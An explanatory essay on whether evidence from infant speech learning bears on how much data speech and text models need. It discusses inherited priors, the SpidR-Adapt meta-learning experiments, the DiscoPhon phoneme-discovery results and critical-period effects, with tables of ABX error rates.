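Even rules that take up little space can save a learner a lot of experience. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, showed this with a network of 636,010 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. They trained a second, much smaller network to act as its genome. The small network takes the code numbers of any two neurons in the large one and computes how strong the connection between them should be. They alternated between training the large network on digits and fitting the small one to the resulting connections.

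The small network had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the large network it generated. The large network recognised 94 percent of digits correctly with no further training. A network that starts from random parameters recognises 10 percent and needs about 20 passes through 60,000 images to reach 98 percent. When the small network had 1,038 times fewer parameters than the large one, the large network's accuracy before training was still 79 percent.

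The genome's size limits how much evolution can store, but not how much experience a stored rule can replace. For example, a rule for ignoring differences between voices might take up little of the genome but take a learner many hours to discover.

The experiment has limits as a model of infants. The compression was far milder than the brain would need. In a test with colour photographs, networks with inherited connections started at a higher point on the same learning curve but didn't learn faster. Inheritance also helped only if the new task resembled the old one. Networks that had inherited connections for digits were slightly slower at learning to recognise clothes than networks that started with random connections.

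Evolution can't have stored the sounds of English, because any healthy infant can learn any language and languages change within centuries. It could have stored what stays the same across generations, such as how the mouth and throat shape sound. Much of what it stored may be older than language. Zador notes that modern humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years, so language probably relies mostly on kinds of brain circuits that other mammals also have. Infants would then inherit good general hearing and perhaps a talent for learning languages. Researchers have tried giving each of these to a model.

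### A model that starts with a newborn's hearing

Poli and colleagues trained a network on 500 hours of animal calls and everyday noises, such as vehicles and rain, after filtering out speech and music. They then trained it on up to 500 hours of English or Japanese. Both stages used contrastive predictive coding. The table gives average ABX scores for English and Japanese sounds. All three recordings in each trial came from the same speaker.

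| Starting point | Before training on the test language | After 500 hours of the test language |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 62.3% | 95.3% |
| 500 hours of animal and everyday sounds | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| 500 hours of speech in 18 other languages | 92.7% | 95.1% |
| Plain acoustic description, with no network | 90.7% | not applicable |

Most of the rise from 62 to 92 percent comes from how poor a random start is, so it doesn't show that experience with other sounds can replace a great deal of speech. The plain acoustic description, a fixed list of numbers for the energy at different frequencies, scores 90.7 percent without any learning, and a newborn's inner ear does a similar analysis. Training on animal calls and rain therefore added less than two points to what an ear might provide.

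By 500 hours, the network that began with animal calls had lost its head start and scored slightly lower than the one that began from random parameters. Poli and colleagues suspect that some of its neurons were still devoted to other sounds. With roughly an infant's amount of speech, the starting point made almost no difference to the final score, which is the best reply to the objection from evolution. However, the recordings were clean, and the networks could go through them up to 100 times, whereas an infant can't replay a year of speech. This repetition may have made up for a poor start.

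The starting point did affect the path to that score. From a random start, a network trained on Japanese got steadily better at distinguishing English r and l. When the network was first trained on animal calls and everyday sounds, its score on r and l stayed level during the Japanese training, which is closer to the small decline in Japanese infants. Poli and colleagues produced an actual decline only by training a network on 500 hours of English before Japanese. They acknowledge that this isn't a realistic start for a Japanese infant, but it shows that such a network can lose a contrast that it initially distinguishes very well.

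Experience with other sounds may also help learners detect more abstract patterns. *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models* (De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema, 2025) cites an experiment in which networks trained on music or everyday sounds detected patterns in sequences of tones and syllables in a more human-like way than networks trained on speech alone. The paper suggests that evolution may have prepared infants for language partly by adapting their hearing to sounds other than speech.

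### A model that practises learning languages

Luthra and colleagues tried to make a model better at learning languages. Their model, SpidR-Adapt, repeatedly learns a language from a small amount of speech, and the training program adjusts the model's starting parameters to improve the next attempt. The researchers compare each attempt to a lifetime and the adjustments to evolution.

1. The program makes a copy of the model with the current starting parameters. It resets the parts of the copy that make predictions, because these tend to fill up with the sounds of earlier languages.
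2. In the inner loop, the copy trains for 1,800 updates on ten hours of speech in one of 19 languages, without transcripts or labels.
3. In the outer loop, the copy trains for another 200 updates on the same language, this time with labels that identify the phonemes.
4. The program shifts the starting parameters slightly in the direction in which the labels moved the copy.

The rule for the last step, applied to each parameter, is

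new start = old start − β × (value after inner loop − value after outer loop),

where β sets the size of the shift. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, reaches 0.62 in the inner loop and drops to 0.57 in the outer loop. If β is 0.01, the new starting value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.4995. Only the correction from the labels counts, and the program averages it over eight copies that train at once. Training lasted for 800 of these rounds.

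Luthra and colleagues then tested how well models adapted to three new languages, English, French and German, after training in the ordinary way on the 19 languages. Some of the models had phoneme labels in every tenth update of that training. The table gives average error rates on the ABX test with different speakers, by the amount of unlabelled speech in the new language.

| Training on the 19 languages | None | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
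|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no labels | 6.60% | 6.44% | 5.99% | 5.68% | 5.48% |
| Nested loops, no labels in either | 5.97% | 5.82% | 5.72% | 5.45% | 5.38% |
| Nested loops, labels in the outer loop only | 15.12% | 5.96% | 5.26% | 4.92% | 4.83% |
| Ordinary, some labels | 5.42% | 5.36% | 5.06% | 4.93% | 4.88% |
| SpidR-Adapt (nested loops, labels in both stages) | 5.28% | 5.23% | 4.96% | 4.76% | 4.77% |

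Models trained on 6,000 hours of the test language alone had an error rate of 5.47 percent. With labels in the outer loop only, the nested loops had a lower error rate after one hour of the new language, while ordinary training without labels needed 100 hours to match the 5.47 percent. In the version published in 2026, Luthra and colleagues therefore report that their method is a hundred times as data-efficient as standard training on many languages.

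However, the full SpidR-Adapt and a model given ordinary training with some labels both beat the 6,000-hour models before receiving any speech in the new language. Most of that success must come from phoneme labels in other languages rather than from fast learning in the new one. Infants get no such labels, and in Zador's account the only signal guiding evolution is a crude one, the number of offspring an animal leaves. The fairest comparison with infants is therefore the version trained without labels at any stage, which still needed only ten hours of speech to match the 6,000-hour models.

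One hour of speech does not teach the model a language either. To test words and grammar, Luthra and colleagues trained another network on 6,000 hours of English audiobooks, using SpidR-Adapt to process the sound. They gave SpidR-Adapt itself one hour of English. The combined system picked real words over made-up ones 64 percent of the time and grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones 54 percent of the time, while guessing would score 50 percent. The researchers acknowledge that training the additional network is not data-efficient.

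### The audio spent beforehand

SpidR-Adapt did most of its learning before it was trained on the new language, whether English, French or German. By then it had already trained on 5,700 hours of unlabelled speech and 372 hours with phoneme labels. This total of about 6,070 hours is slightly more than the 6,000 hours given to the models it beat, and an infant who hears a thousand hours of speech a year would take about six years to hear that much.

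Luthra and colleagues could reply that a developer has to do the earlier training only once. If the same model then learned 100 new languages, that training would average about 61 hours per language. This is a good reason to use the method for languages with few recordings. But it also suggests a problem with the sufficiency argument, because an infant's thousand hours may likewise be only what each new learner needs in addition to what evolution has already provided.

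The earlier training may have helped so much partly because the languages were similar. The unlabelled speech came from the European Parliament, and many of its languages are related to English, French or German. SpidR-Adapt started with a higher error rate, 8.4 percent, on a second set of languages: Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian. Ten hours of speech reduced this to 6.0 percent, a much bigger improvement than in the first set. These recordings came from a different source, so the languages may not fully explain the difference.

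The nested loops also couldn't replace ordinary training. When Luthra and colleagues started them from random parameters, the error rate was still about 33 percent after 100 hours of the new language.

SpidR-Adapt also inherits more information than an infant could. Its parameters, about 90 million at the usual 32 bits each, take up 2.9 billion bits. That is nearly half the capacity of the human genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Evolution could pass on something similar only in a far more compressed form.

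*Lightweight Adaptation of Self-Supervised Features using Discovered Spoken-Term Pairs* (Abrahamson, Visser and Kamper, 2026) compares SpidR-Adapt with a simpler method. This method uses the large version of WavLM, a speech model that Microsoft trained on 94,000 hours of mostly English speech, and leaves its parameters unchanged. A program searches recordings for pairs of similar stretches, which are often the same word spoken twice. A small added network then learns to predict one member of each pair from the other, which tends to remove differences in voice and keep what the words have in common. The table gives ABX error rates with different speakers.

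| Method | English (6 hours) | Xitsonga (1.2 hours) | French (2.3 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM alone | 6.91% | 4.88% | 9.82% |
| WavLM with the small network | 5.87% | 3.04% | 7.90% |
| SpidR-Adapt without labels | 7.78% | 3.52% | 6.43% |
| SpidR-Adapt with labels in earlier training | 6.63% | 3.30% | 5.51% |

The simpler method did better on English and on Xitsonga, a Bantu language of southern Africa, but worse on French. The English result is a poor test of adaptation because WavLM had already been trained on English. SpidR-Adapt's English scores changed little between ten minutes and six hours of speech, and stayed close to its scores before adaptation.

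Abrahamson and colleagues tested only the versions of SpidR-Adapt that use no labels in the outer loop, which Luthra and colleagues had found to adapt more slowly. They also had to train it in smaller batches than its developers did. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well the best version performs. It still shows that a network with enough earlier training can adapt to a new language within an hour or two by a quite different method, so the nested loops may not be essential.

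Prior training seems to matter most when speech in the new language is scarce. It was essential in the experiments with an hour of speech, but made almost no difference after 500 hours of clean recordings and many repetitions. The assumption that nothing else can substitute for data is therefore least safe for claims that a model should need very little data.

Children also choose what to attend to and when to watch, act or ask, as Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. In current AI, they argue, engineers do this work by collecting and filtering the data and deciding what the model should predict. So a count of hours also leaves out what engineers contribute to the model. Even the randomly initialised network in Poli and colleagues' study had a design that other researchers had already optimised for speech.

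### Whether the task is the same

An infant and a speech model both have to learn which differences in sound matter, but a good ABX score is only part of this. In *DiscoPhon*, Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out the phonemes of a new language, as a linguist would in an unfamiliar community. Their best model, trained on 6,000 hours of other languages and then on ten hours of the new one, had an ABX error rate of about 5 percent.

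The researchers then had the model sort the sound at each moment into one of 256 units. They matched each unit to the phoneme it most often occurred with and compared the result with a correct transcription. The model made about 62 errors per 100 phonemes, ranging from 41 in Basque to 96 in Mandarin. Most errors were insertions, where the model added phonemes that weren't there. With only one unit per phoneme, plus one for silence, it made more than 130 errors per 100 phonemes.

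Whether this puts the model behind infants depends on what infants have learned. If Feldman and colleagues are right that one-year-olds have only a perceptual space, infants might fail the DiscoPhon test too, and ABX is a reasonable basis for comparison. If infants already have the consonants and vowels of their language, these models are well behind them. Many of the errors may also be easy to fix, since Poli, Khentout and colleagues think smoothing the model's output over time would remove many of the insertions. Luthra and colleagues report that SpidR-Adapt makes only about 37 errors per 100 phonemes on the same benchmark after ten hours.

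The training task can also differ. In Yoo's experiment, the same recordings made a network better or worse at distinguishing phonemes depending on what it had to predict, so no number of hours of recordings can be enough for every model.

The premise fails altogether for text models. De Heer Kloots and colleagues point out that speech is continuous, whereas text is already divided into separate units, such as letters and words. A text model never has to learn that two different recordings contain the same r, which is much of what an infant learns about sounds in the first year.

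Text also omits information that speech contains. *Do you like coffee or tea?* can be a yes-or-no question or a request to choose, and a speaker's intonation usually shows which. Conversely, spelling distinguishes some words that sound the same, such as *sun* and *son*. Learning from text is therefore easier in some ways and harder in others than learning from speech. Evidence about how infants learn speech sounds applies directly to speech models, but only by analogy to text models.

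The analogy is especially weak as a guide to quantity. A one-year-old who has heard a thousand hours of speech, or nine million words at 9,000 words an hour, can say only a few of them and can't yet form sentences. The infant has learned mainly how the language sounds, which a text model doesn't need to learn, so the nine million figure doesn't show how much text is enough for a model. To estimate how much text a model needs for grammar, researchers have to look at older children or train text models on small amounts of text.

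The lesson that a well-prepared learner needs less data could still apply to text, but we can't use the infant evidence on speech sounds to estimate how many words a model needs.

### Whether a model needs its language early

Early input has an unusually strong effect on how people hear speech sounds. The evidence for extending the timing argument from infants to learning systems in general is much weaker. Blurring images early in training did lasting harm to image classifiers, but in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, the speech model HuBERT learned English sounds no worse when its training on English started later.

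Starting a second language late also did no noticeable harm to Poli and colleagues' networks. A network trained on 500 hours of English and then 500 hours of Japanese scored 96.2 percent on Japanese sounds, compared with 95.8 percent for one trained only on Japanese. A network trained in the opposite order scored 94.5 percent on English sounds, compared with 94.7 percent for one trained only on English.

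A supporter of the timing argument could reply that earlier learning does interfere with later learning in some models, such as SpidR-Adapt. Luthra and colleagues ran the version that uses labels only in the outer loop, with and without the step that resets the parts that make predictions. The table gives error rates on the set of languages that includes Swahili and Tamil.

| Prediction parts | 10 minutes of the new language | 1 hour | 10 hours |
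|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 7.13% | 7.09% | 6.78% |
| Reset | 8.60% | 6.79% | 5.73% |

The model that kept these parts did better at first but then barely improved. This resembles entrenchment, but the engineers could overcome the problem by erasing part of the model and letting it relearn, whereas a Japanese adult can't erase the consonant that makes English r and l sound alike.

Engineers can also restore a model's plasticity by raising its learning rate again when a new language arrives. During SpidR-Adapt's training, the learning-rate schedule restarted every 2,000 updates. If late text changes a model less than early text because the rate has fallen, that results from a schedule the developer chose and can change.

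Developers can also choose the order of a model's training data, whereas an infant hears speech in whatever order it comes. They can mix the target language in from the start, save it for the end or repeat a small amount many times. Some developers put valuable material last. Meta, for example, gave more weight to high-quality text near the end of Llama 3's training, as the learning rate fell towards zero.

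The timing argument might become stronger if models learned more independently. Dupoux and colleagues note that current models learn essentially nothing after their developers release them, and propose systems that would keep learning from experience and control when and how they learn. Engineers would no longer choose the order of the data or restore plasticity for each new language. Such a system's early experience could then affect how easily it learns later, much as it does for a person who moves abroad.
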